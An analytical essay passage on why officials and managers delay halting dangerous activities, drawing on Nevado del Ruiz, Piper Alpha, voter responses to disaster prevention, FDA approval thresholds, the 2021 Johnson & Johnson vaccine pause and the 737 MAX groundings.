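### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz is a glacier-covered volcano in the Colombian Andes. On the night of 13 November 1985, a fairly small eruption melted about a tenth of its ice by area, according to Scientific American's *The Nevado del Ruiz Lahars*. The water mixed with volcanic debris and rushed down the valleys as lahars, or volcanic mudflows, at about 30 kilometres an hour. One buried Armero, and the eruption killed some 23,000 people in all.

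Officials had a year's notice that something was wrong. Earthquakes and gas emissions near the crater had begun in November 1984, and scientists installed seismographs during the late spring and summer of 1985, according to the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano* (1991). In September a steam explosion sent a smaller mudflow down one of the valleys. In October scientists produced a hazard map that showed Armero in the path of future flows. A mudflow in 1845 had already killed about 1,000 people in the same valley. But the scientists couldn't say when the volcano would erupt, or whether it would erupt at all.

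The burden of evacuating Armero depended heavily on timing. If officials had moved its nearly 30,000 people after the September explosion, they would have had to keep them away for nine weeks before the eruption justified the order. Residents would have lost wages and harvests without knowing when they could go home, and each quiet week would have made the order look more like a false alarm. An evacuation on the last evening would have meant one night on higher ground, and the mud took more than two hours to reach the town.

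Waiting was therefore a defensible plan, provided that someone detected the eruption and the warning got through. In terms of the halt threshold, officials were betting that a late evacuation would be almost as effective as an early one and far cheaper. Waiting failed because the emergency plan was unfinished and the warnings failed that night.

The town, the regional government and national agencies shared responsibility, while the scientists could only advise. Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, reconstructed the year of decisions and concluded that the authorities had on the whole behaved responsibly, but had been unwilling to accept the economic and political damage from an early evacuation or a false alarm. He also found that scientists had foreseen the hazard correctly but couldn't forecast the eruption precisely enough for a reliable last-minute warning.

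This is about as close as a retrospective comes to describing a personal threshold, but only the political part of Voight's phrase fits. The economic cost of emptying a town fell on the residents, and it belongs in the halt threshold because a minister with no fear of blame would also have counted it. Voight doesn't say how much weight officials gave to each consideration, and they may not have known themselves.

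Other causes had nothing to do with careers. Institutions were sceptical for months before the September explosion. In PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability*, Armero resident Gabrielina Ferruccio recalls going to the church for advice on the last evening, as ash fell on the town. The priest told her to enjoy the beautiful show. He wasn't responsible for ordering an evacuation and had no blame to avoid. He apparently didn't believe that the town was in danger.

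EARTH Magazine's *Nevado del Ruiz eruption triggers deadly lahars* reports Voight's view that the eruption was in many ways no surprise, but emergency management still failed. Fear of a false alarm is a well-supported partial explanation for the weeks of waiting. It explains much less about the final hours, when leaving would have meant little sacrifice but too few people understood the danger or heard a clear order.

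### Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by the American company Occidental. Pipelines connected it to other platforms, including Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan. On 6 July 1988 workers restarted a pump without knowing that a safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Gas liquids leaked and exploded, and the fires killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry.

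Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, give the times of the main events, which show how quickly a halt lost its value.

| Time | On Piper Alpha | On the neighbouring platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 22.00 | First explosion, followed by an oil fire; communications fail | Tartan and Claymore keep pumping oil |
| 22.20 | The gas line from Tartan bursts | Both still pumping |
| 22.40 | Fire continues | Tartan starts to shut down oil production |
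| 22.50 | A second gas line bursts | Claymore still pumping |
| 23.00 | Fire continues | Claymore starts to shut down oil production |
| 23.20 | The gas line to Claymore bursts | Both shutting down or shut down |

The platforms sent their oil ashore through a shared line. A valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from Tartan and Claymore flowed backwards onto the burning platform, where it fed a pool of fire beneath the gas lines until they burst. Macleod and Richardson judge that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but that the neighbouring platforms could not have emptied the gas lines in time. They also consider Piper Alpha doomed once the first gas line burst. If they are right, a halt could have helped for only about twenty minutes, and both platforms began shutting down after that.

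Managers on the other platforms knew that Piper Alpha was in trouble but not how badly. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarises the Cullen report, they assumed that someone would tell them to shut down if necessary. The explosion had cut off Piper Alpha, the most obvious source of that instruction, and they kept producing for another 30 to 60 minutes. A needless shutdown would have meant losing some hours of production and having the trouble of restarting. With 226 lives at risk, even a small chance that stopping would help would have justified it.

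Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* reports that the crews on Tartan and Claymore did not feel empowered to stop production without instructions from shore. They may have feared being blamed for lost oil, or they may have sincerely believed that the decision belonged to somebody else. The Center for Chemical Process Safety adds that platform managers had no training in how to respond to an emergency on another platform, and that different companies ran the various platforms. There is direct evidence of unclear authority and poor information, but fear of blame is only inferred from the word "empowered".

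Poor information lowers a manager's estimate of p, so the danger seems to fall short of any threshold. Unclear authority keeps the manager from comparing p with a threshold at all. Either could lead a manager with no fear of blame to keep pumping. The default made this worse, because production continued unless someone ordered a halt, and the emergency had knocked out a main channel for giving that order.

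Commercial pressure is clearer in an earlier decision. A speaker named Rae told a National Academies workshop that Piper Alpha would normally shut down for three to six weeks in summer so that workers could test its safety valves. In 1988, he said, demand for oil and the cash flow were too high for Occidental to consider a shutdown, so the company did the work with the platform running. The valve missing from the pump had been removed for that work. Occidental chose not to halt even though it had plenty of time to decide and knew what a shutdown would cost.

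About a year before the fire, an engineering report also warned Occidental's managers that a large gas fire could make it hard to evacuate the platform safely. They discounted the likelihood of such a fire, citing existing protective systems. In September 1987 a rigger died in an accident that exposed faults in the work permit system, which later failed to alert the operators to the missing valve. The company pleaded guilty over the death but made no substantial improvements. *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* traces most of the errors behind the fire to the company's structure, procedures and culture. Managers seem to have believed that things were going well, largely because nobody had reported otherwise. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they privately thought the platform unsafe and kept quiet to save their careers.

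The blame fell mainly on the company. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the inquiry had faulted Occidental's training and safety procedures, and that the government had sent the inquiry's report to Scotland's chief prosecutor to consider charges. A manager deciding in the spring of 1988 whether to cancel the summer shutdown could easily foresee the lost revenue, but would have had to imagine all this to give b its proper weight.

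The personal threshold can include that revenue. Suppose that a halt brings the leader an extra loss k, through missed targets or a smaller bonus, whether or not a disaster was coming. The threshold becomes (a + k) / (a + b + r). With the first set of invented numbers and k = 10, it is 30 / 150, or 20 percent. The threshold is also 20 percent for a leader who has no money at stake but whose blame for a disaster is halved by omission bias. Both leaders would wait for the same evidence, so nobody could tell from the length of the delay whether profit or blame had caused it.

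## Whether voters reward prevention

In the personal threshold, r is the credit a leader can expect for a precaution that people later learn was right. Political scientists have looked for this credit in election results, mostly after floods and storms. They can check whether governments win more votes by spending money before a disaster to prevent it or limit the damage (prevention or preparedness), or afterwards to help the victims (relief).

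### Federal money and presidential votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every American county. The Census Bureau records federal spending by county and programme, and they used the programme descriptions to sort disaster spending into relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood-control works, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. They excluded a grant programme for fire departments that grew after September 2001 and mostly concerned terrorism, though including it hardly changed the results. They took figures for property and crop damage from a separate database covering every event that cost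 at least $50,000.

The federal government spent far more on relief, and the gap grew. These are the amounts per person over the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars:

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

Healy and Malhotra estimated whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose. They compared each county with itself across elections, which removes the effect of lasting differences between counties, such as a habit of voting Republican or being on a flood plain. They also allowed for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous share of the county's vote.

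When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative but well within the range of chance. The margin of error rules out a reward for preparedness more than about 15 percent as large as the reward for relief, for the same step on a logarithmic scale, but it doesn't rule out a mild punishment.

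The sums in the right-hand column are tiny, and few people could have noticed 53 cents' worth of flood protection. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that bigger projects, which are easier to see, won more votes. But they had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had heard of the projects.

They also found that relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect. Since 99.6 percent of preparedness money also went to shared purposes, voters may have been rewarding money that reached them, whether it came before or after a disaster. The remaining 0.4 percent is too little to test this.

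### How one dollar becomes fifteen

The neglect of preparedness matters more if preparedness works. To test whether it does, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with the preparedness money spent there during the previous two election cycles. They controlled for earlier damage because money tends to go to places that have just had a disaster, and those places usually suffer less damage afterwards whatever the government does.

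They estimated that 1 percent more preparedness spending reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the reduction was about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1 percent was $6.7 million. By this estimate, each extra dollar avoided $7.37 of damage.

The $7.37 covers a single four-year cycle, but a levee lasts longer. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the benefit shrinks by 6 percent a year as the works wear out, and they discounted future savings by 4 percent a year because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. Over four years these rates compound to 26 and 17 percent, so each cycle's saving is worth about two thirds of the one before. Adding up all future cycles multiplies the $7.37 by roughly 2.1, to about $15.

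The figure has been widely quoted, usually without its uncertainty. The standard error on the 0.105 implies a 95 percent interval of very roughly $3 to $27, which doesn't include uncertainty about the assumed rates of wear and interest. The figure is also an average. Healy and Malhotra point out that if governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will achieve less than the last one. But the calculation counts only property and crops, so it leaves out any lives saved. Even the bottom of the interval suggests that the country was spending too little on preparedness.

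### Voters who want prevention and vote against it

Healy and Malhotra call these voters "myopic" in the narrow sense that they reward disaster spending only after a disaster has happened. Their tests don't support the usual sense of "short-sighted". Voters who think only of the recent past should respond most to spending in the year before an election, and these voters didn't. Nor did they reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, for which the credit plainly belonged to the incumbent.

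Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, showed with a formal model that fully rational voters could produce the same pattern. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness*, explains that this result depends on assuming that politicians know better than voters whether prevention is needed, and that some politicians are corrupt, meaning they profit personally from prevention spending.

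In a simplified version with invented numbers, 80 of every 100 politicians are honest and 20 are corrupt, and in any one term there is a 1 in 4 chance that the risk of flooding justifies a new dam. The politician knows whether it does, but the voters don't. Honest politicians build only when the dam is needed, so 20 of the 80 build. All 20 corrupt politicians build, for the kickbacks. When voters see a dam going up, there is therefore an even chance that the politician is corrupt, compared with a 1 in 5 chance for an unknown challenger. It makes sense for them to vote for the challenger, even if they badly want necessary dams.

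Honest politicians can foresee that voters will take a dam as a sign of corruption. If they care enough about staying in office, they stop building even when the danger is serious, which makes a dam a still stronger sign of corruption. Corrupt politicians who want to be re-elected hold back too. Hardly anyone builds, and an incumbent who hasn't built looks no worse than a challenger, so voters keep the incumbent. In Gailmard and Patty's model, too, voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

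Relief does not raise the same suspicion because everyone can see the flood. Honest and corrupt politicians would both send aid, so sending it is no evidence of corruption. If the need for a dam were equally visible, all 100 politicians in the example would build one, and voters would have no reason for suspicion.

Short-sighted voters and the voters in this model would need different remedies. Learning that a dollar of preparedness saves fifteen might persuade someone who undervalues the future, but a voter in the model could already know that and still have no reliable way to tell whether a particular dam is needed now. They can't rely on the word of the politician who wants to build it, who might profit from the contracts. Outside confirmation of the danger would help, as would rules that stop politicians from profiting. The online commenters who doubted OpenAI's motive for pausing faced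 a similar problem.

The model shows that careful, far-sighted voters could have produced Healy and Malhotra's results, but it doesn't show that they did. Hartmann tested part of the reasoning in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. In each of six rounds, respondents chose between two hypothetical parliamentary candidates after a flood. Hartmann randomly varied what each candidate had done before and after the flood and whether those efforts had worked. Relief efforts earned more support than preparedness efforts, but preparedness that worked earned about as much as relief that worked. Respondents also rewarded preparedness more after repeatedly seeing it succeed.

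This suggests that the Malawian respondents liked prevention but doubted that politicians could deliver it. Hartmann found no evidence that suspicion of corruption explained the doubt. This is only weak evidence against Gailmard and Patty, however, because Hartmann's respondents knew how corrupt each candidate was and how likely a disaster was, and so didn't have to infer either from the candidate's spending.

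### French mayors from 2008 to 2020

Voters might judge a mayor's work on flood defences better than a national government's, because the mayor is closer to it. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French municipalities whose mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Mayors who expect to lose may choose not to run, which would make the remaining ones look safer than they are, so Morvan and Paty corrected for this selection with a Heckman model.

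Morvan and Paty found that a natural disaster significantly reduced a mayor's chance of re-election. Natural hazard prevention plans reduced the damage to the municipal budget when a disaster came, but voters did not reward mayors for having them. Voters did reward investment spending and debt reduction, so they paid some attention to municipal policy. Only about 20 percent of municipalities had a plan in 2008, and Morvan and Paty assume that hazard prevention had not yet become a major issue for local residents.

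French mayors can also be prosecuted. After storm Xynthia killed 29 residents of La Faute-sur-Mer, the town's mayor received a two-year sentence for manslaughter. In the personal threshold, b for a French mayor was well above zero, while r was close to zero. Healy and Malhotra, by contrast, found that disaster damage itself did not clearly reduce votes for the president's party.

Hartmann cites two studies in which voters punished politicians less for a disaster when effective relief followed, which amounts to a lower b. In the earlier invented example, with a = 20 and no credit for prevention, a leader's personal threshold rises from 16.7 to 25 percent if the leader expects generous relief to cut the blame for a disaster from 100 to 60. Voters' gratitude for relief can therefore discourage leaders from prevention even when voters have nothing against it.

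### What people say they want

The preferences described above are inferred from votes. People express much more support for prevention when asked directly. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent in the group that received no extra information gave 48 percent to preparedness.

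Some respondents first read that more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they gave preparedness about $5.3 million more than the uninformed group, which gave it $44.4 million. Reading a description of what relief involves barely changed other respondents' answers. Bechtel and Mannino conclude that people hold back partly because they underestimate how well preparedness works. The increase was modest, considering that respondents had read about savings of 93 percent.

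People who had lived through disasters were not consistently more supportive of preparedness, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured experience by respondents' own reports or by records of damage in their counties. The most patient third of respondents gave preparedness about $2 million more than the least patient, so short-sightedness in the ordinary sense probably plays a small part.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, read the 48 percent as mass support for preparedness investment, and theirs is the better reading. Bechtel and Mannino stress that the figure is significantly below half and write of mass opposition. But by their own count, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so the actual share for preparedness was around 3 percent.

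The 48 percent is still weak evidence. Respondents were dividing imaginary money between two options, and someone without strong views might also choose a split near the middle. Answers to another survey question suggest that people weren't calculating very closely. The question described a river that floods once in ten years and a dam that would save about $20 million, at a cost of $2 million, $8 million or $14 million depending on the version. Average support was about 63 on a 100-point scale for the most expensive dam and only 5 points higher for the cheapest.

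Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023 to see whether support for prevention would hold up under tougher questions. Their paper appeared in its final form in the Journal of Politics in April 2026. In 2021, 69 percent put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent put relief first. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the researchers mentioned the distinction, 30 percent of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33 percent brought up relief.

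The most relevant experiment asked people to imagine a governor seeking re-election. Each respondent rated governors who had and hadn't raised spending on prevention, and governors who had and hadn't raised spending on relief. Respondents read that the governor had paid for any increase by raising taxes and cutting other programmes. Raising prevention spending won 3.3 times as much extra support as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

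### Legislators' guesses about voters

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) studied what state legislators think their voters want. They told members of the public how much their state spent on preparedness and relief, how that compared with the national average, and what the state had lost in past disasters. According to Gilens and colleagues, respondents on average wanted about six times the current spending on both. State legislators, however, believed that their constituents cared more about relief. A policy brief on the research, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief.

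Survey respondents can easily say they want six times as much of everything, so a legislator might reasonably discount that answer. The gap between the two groups is harder to dismiss, because the public supported both kinds of spending while legislators expected it to prefer one. Gilens and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of local politicians in Canada, which found that those who believed voters look beyond the short term were more supportive of long-term investment. This may be because politicians believe whatever suits the policies they already favour.

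Press coverage can increase local officials' support for infrastructure repairs. In an experiment by Mullin and Hansen, cited by Gilens and colleagues, officials who learned that a local newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase.

### Survey answers against votes

Votes have consequences that survey answers don't, so Gilens and colleagues looked for real decisions about prevention. They found 11 measures on natural disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved nine of them (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all such referendums in a similar period, a rate that would have meant about eight approvals. The comparison shows that voters don't shun prevention, but a difference of about one measure can't show that they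 favour it over other causes. Legislatures also choose when to hold such votes, and some came soon after a disaster.

California's Proposition 1E, a 2006 ballot measure, raised money for flood control. Gilens and colleagues use it to show that people vote as they tell pollsters they will, since it had 59.6 percent support in the last poll and won 64.3 percent of the vote. Healy and Malhotra had earlier used it as an example of delayed prevention. Experts had warned about flooding in California's Central Valley for some time, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina, which the official ballot argument mentioned. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as a top priority in late 2006, but by mid-2008 only 2 percent of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern in the rebuilding. The questions differed, so the true drop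 was probably smaller.

The surveys and the county results mostly measure different things. Respondents learned in a sentence what the governor had done, while voters in a real election would have had to find out for themselves. The survey also defined prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the danger is real and the money will be well spent. Voters in Gailmard and Patty's model can't tell whether either is true. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Short, one of the survey's authors, told officials to feel emboldened but attached similar conditions. He expected no backlash if the spending wasn't wasteful, had support from both parties and came with an explanation, though voters who could reliably recognise waste would have little trouble rewarding prevention anyway.

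Both sets of results can therefore be right. People approve of prevention in general and of politicians they know have funded it, but they rarely know who has, and often can't judge whether it was needed. Punishment by voters has the least evidence of the possible reasons why officials neglect prevention. Gailmard and Patty's model predicts it, but neither the American counties nor the French municipalities clearly show it. Voter indifference is much better documented, and politicians seem to mistake it for a preference for relief. It is uncertain how much this mistake matters, because even a legislator who understood voters perfectly would gain little from preparedness that nobody noticed.

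The spending in these studies is also much milder than a halt. A preparedness programme that takes a dollar or so from each person over three years creates few enemies, so *a* in the formula is small and the worst a politician can usually expect is silence. Halting a technology takes a product, a job or a treatment away from particular people, who will notice at once and know whom to blame. Voters' approval of flood defences is weak evidence of how they would react to a halt. They can accept far heavier burdens when they can see the danger, as they did in the pandemic lockdowns, but officials who halt a technology early usually have to act before the public can see the danger.

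## Cases in which halting was the safer choice for the decision-maker

The legislators who neglected flood defences and the managers who kept pumping oil towards Piper Alpha expected little reward for stopping a danger early. Some officials have the opposite incentive. If they allow something that kills people, everyone can see who allowed it, while the people harmed by too much caution may never know it harmed them.

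Drug regulators are the usual example. In the US, companies cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Approving a drug that harms people is a missed alarm, and keeping out a drug that would have helped is a false alarm.

### Drug approval and the "invisible graveyard"

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from a free-market foundation, argues that the FDA is too slow because its two kinds of mistake are not equally visible. When the agency approves a bad drug, newspapers can find the victims and tell their stories. When it fails to approve a good one, people also die, but they lie in what the article calls "an invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a policy centre that takes the same side, also attributes the FDA's caution to fear of blame for products it has approved. On this account, the blame for a needless halt (*a* in the formula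 for the personal threshold) is close to zero, so even a small chance of harm makes refusal the better choice for the official.

The argument explains why officials might be too cautious, but it does not show whether they are. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tested this in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* by asking how strict a drug trial should be if the only aim were to minimise harm to patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out the method in a working paper with the same title.

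A trial can make a useless drug look effective by chance. By convention, regulators accept a 2.5 percent risk of this, whatever the disease. One study instead calculated the best risk to accept for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States. As a worst case, it assumed that a useless drug also has side effects, and it set the harm of approving one at 0.07 per patient on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). It set the harm of rejecting an effective drug equal to the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and years lived with disability. Severity was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The study assumed that a drug had an even chance of working before its trial, then searched for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm, including harm to patients in the trial and to those waiting for its result.

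For the day the results come in, their assumptions imply the same rule as the personal threshold without the credit term, with harm to patients in place of blame. If p is the probability that the drug is useless, c₁ the harm of approving a useless drug and c₂ the harm of rejecting an effective one, rejection is better when

p > c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

For pancreatic cancer this threshold is 0.71 / 0.78, so the FDA should reject a drug only if it is more than 91 percent likely to be useless. For prostate cancer the threshold is 0.05 / 0.12, or about 42 percent.

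In the published version, the best risk of approving a useless drug was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the convention. For prostate cancer it was only 1.2 to 1.5 percent. The working paper gives figures for the other diseases, of which these are a selection:

| Disease | Severity | Patients in the US | Best risk of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
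| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 27.9 percent |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 16.6 percent |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1 million | 5.1 percent |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 8.9 million | 3.3 percent |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 1.3 percent |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 1.2 percent |

The convention is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases. It is too lax for diabetes, prostate cancer, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but these five make up about three quarters of all the cases in the working paper (someone with two diseases counts twice). So the FDA looks not cautious enough when each disease is weighted by its number of cases, even though it looks too cautious for most of the diseases.

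The method probably exaggerates the case for leniency. It counts the whole burden of a disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug, but few drugs are cures. If an effective drug relieved only a fifth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the 91 percent would fall to 67 percent. The figure of 0.07 also comes from medical treatment in general, and a toxic cancer drug could easily do more harm.

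Fear of blame also fits the pattern badly. A regulator worried about visible victims should be strictest with drugs for milder diseases, where a death caused by the drug would stand out, yet the 2.5 percent convention is too lax for those diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the convention to quality control in manufacturing, which suggests that habit explains it as much as fear does. But they studied only the statistical threshold, and fear might matter more when officials judge side effects. The habit is still strong. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expresses some dismay that when the FDA issued draft guidance on trials that combine new results with earlier evidence, the first design approach it proposed was calibration to the conventional error rate.

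### The Johnson & Johnson pause, April 2021

Once a product is in use, it stays in use unless regulators act to stop it. Americans had been receiving Johnson & Johnson's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine for about six weeks when, on 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause. The agencies had received six reports of a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot in the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot.

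*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 21 April reviewers had confirmed 15 cases of the wider clotting syndrome among about 7.98 million doses. All 15 patients were women, 13 of them under 50, and three had died. On 23 April the CDC's advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning about clots. The four who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women. The pause had lasted 11 days, counting the first and last.

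The agencies' estimates suggest that a long halt would have been a bad mistake. Resuming at half the earlier pace would prevent between 586 and 1,435 COVID-19 deaths over six months and cause about 26 cases of the clotting syndrome. Spread evenly, that is very roughly 35 to 87 deaths prevented and one or two clotting cases in 11 days. The pause probably did less harm than these figures imply, because people could have the vaccine later. The balance was also much closer for women aged 18 to 49, for whom a million doses would prevent six COVID-19 deaths and 297 hospital admissions and cause seven clotting cases.

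Those estimates came from the review, so officials didn't have them on 13 April. They knew of six cases but not how many others doctors had missed, and they urgently needed to warn hospitals because the usual treatment for clots, heparin, is the wrong one for this syndrome. A brief halt can be sensible even if it is likely to be a false alarm, provided it produces information quickly. Officials could presumably also foresee that a woman's death after a government-recommended injection would be much easier to connect to their decision than the death of someone who caught COVID-19 while waiting for one. Nothing in the published account shows that this influenced them.

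Critics called the pause a distraction from the push to vaccinate more people. Early polls gave this view some support, since the share of people willing to have the paused vaccine fell from 49 percent before the pause to 19 percent by 19 April. Polls about COVID-19 vaccines in general were mixed. In one, 40 percent of respondents were more willing to be vaccinated than a month earlier, and in another about half of the unvaccinated were less willing.

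Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, tracked vaccine hesitancy daily with web surveys that included 56,193 unvaccinated adults. The share who were hesitant or opposed rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. They concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination.

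That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on stated intentions, not on doses given. Only about 5 to 7 percent of the people who reached the survey pages took part. Hesitancy among the unvaccinated also rises as willing people get vaccinated and leave the group, which may explain much of the earlier trend. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling before the pause and rose during it, a change the overall figures don't show. Some of the reaction may have come from confusion, since *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* (Mishra and Dexter, 2024) found gaps in how well people understood the CDC's messages.

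### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

Regulators don't always halt a technology, even when they have a duty to protect the public and are accountable for victims. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both cases a faulty sensor had led flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

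Between the two crashes, staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, with more than 2,900 deaths. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes the analysis, which the staff prepared on 3 December 2018 and presented to a review board eight days later. The estimate accounted for the emergency directive the FAA had already issued, which reminded pilots how to respond. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the meantime.

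The committee called this gambling with public safety. (Staff of the Democratic majority prepared its report, according to *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).) But the risk the FAA was accepting in December was lower than 15 crashes over 30 years, because that estimate was for a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and only a few hundred were flying. If the risk is proportional to the number of aircraft and the time they fly, the FAA's figures imply only a 2 or 3 percent chance of another crash before July. Whether that justified grounding the fleet depends on the cost of a grounding, and the committee's account of the analysis doesn't include that figure.

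The estimate was weak because FAA staff had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly to the software. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about that test. If one pilot in ten would have failed, the same calculation gives a chance of around 20 percent. The second crash came after only three months. The FAA's figures gave this a probability of about 1 percent, so the crash was strong evidence that the figures were wrong.

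The record of this delay contains little evidence of fear of blame. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told investigators that the changes could wait because pilots were part of the system and the FAA relied on them. In February 2019 he and his colleagues had told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Bahrami also said that he didn't know the details of the risk analysis, and the FAA refused to tell the committee which senior officials did. Perhaps nobody with the power to ground the aircraft ever compared the risk estimate with a threshold, much as nobody on the platforms near Piper Alpha felt entitled to stop the oil. The FAA also changed its account of what it knew. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, testified that the agency hadn't known the root cause of the crash, but later wrote that it had known about the faulty sensor and the software's response.

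### Three days in March 2019

The Ethiopian crash was on Sunday, 10 March. On Monday the FAA told the rest of the world that the aircraft could keep flying, because it had no data from which to draw conclusions. By Tuesday, aviation authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had grounded it, as had airlines in several other countries. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other authority had supplied data to justify a grounding.

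On Wednesday morning Boeing called Bahrami, shared the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft, and reported that a part found at the crash site showed the wing flaps had been retracted. MCAS works only when the flaps are up. Bahrami told Elwell that they needed to ground the fleet. The order came at 3 p.m., less than 21 hours after Elwell's statement.

FAA officials say new data, not the other countries' decisions, led them to ground the aircraft, and the timing supports them. They had held out against ten foreign authorities for at least a day, then changed course within hours of seeing evidence that the crashes had the same cause. But holding out had become steadily harder. In December the FAA could leave the aircraft in the air without a public announcement, but by Tuesday evening its acting head had to issue a statement under his own name defending that choice. If a third aircraft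 had crashed that night, people would have seen the FAA's inaction as a decision rather than an omission.

The other authorities acted faster than the FAA with even less data. Some may have judged that two crashes of a new aircraft in five months were evidence enough, which was a good inference. It is probably also easier to ground a foreign-built aircraft than one built at home. The available evidence doesn't show how much of their speed came from good judgment and how much from self-protection. The FAA's insistence on data could equally be read as rigour or as reluctance to act.

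### A taste for doing something

Some people prefer to act even when nobody will blame them for doing nothing. In *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) call this action bias when the preference is stronger than the reasons for acting justify. In their survey about hypothetical environmental decisions, respondents who could help only one of two sites chose to improve one rather than prevent the other from getting worse, although the wording made it arbitrary which site counted as improved and which as preserved. Some respondents also chose an improvement even when it caused losses elsewhere.

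Action bias sounds like the opposite of omission bias, but Patt and Zeckhauser connect the two, and relate their findings to omission bias where losses are concerned. On this account, people like to cause gains and dislike to cause losses. A halt causes a certain loss in order to prevent a larger one, so it doesn't obviously benefit from a taste for improvement. A visible new programme does. Patt and Zeckhauser suggested that politicians often pass showy but ineffective environmental rules to make an impression, according to The Decision Lab's *Why do we prefer doing something to doing nothing?*

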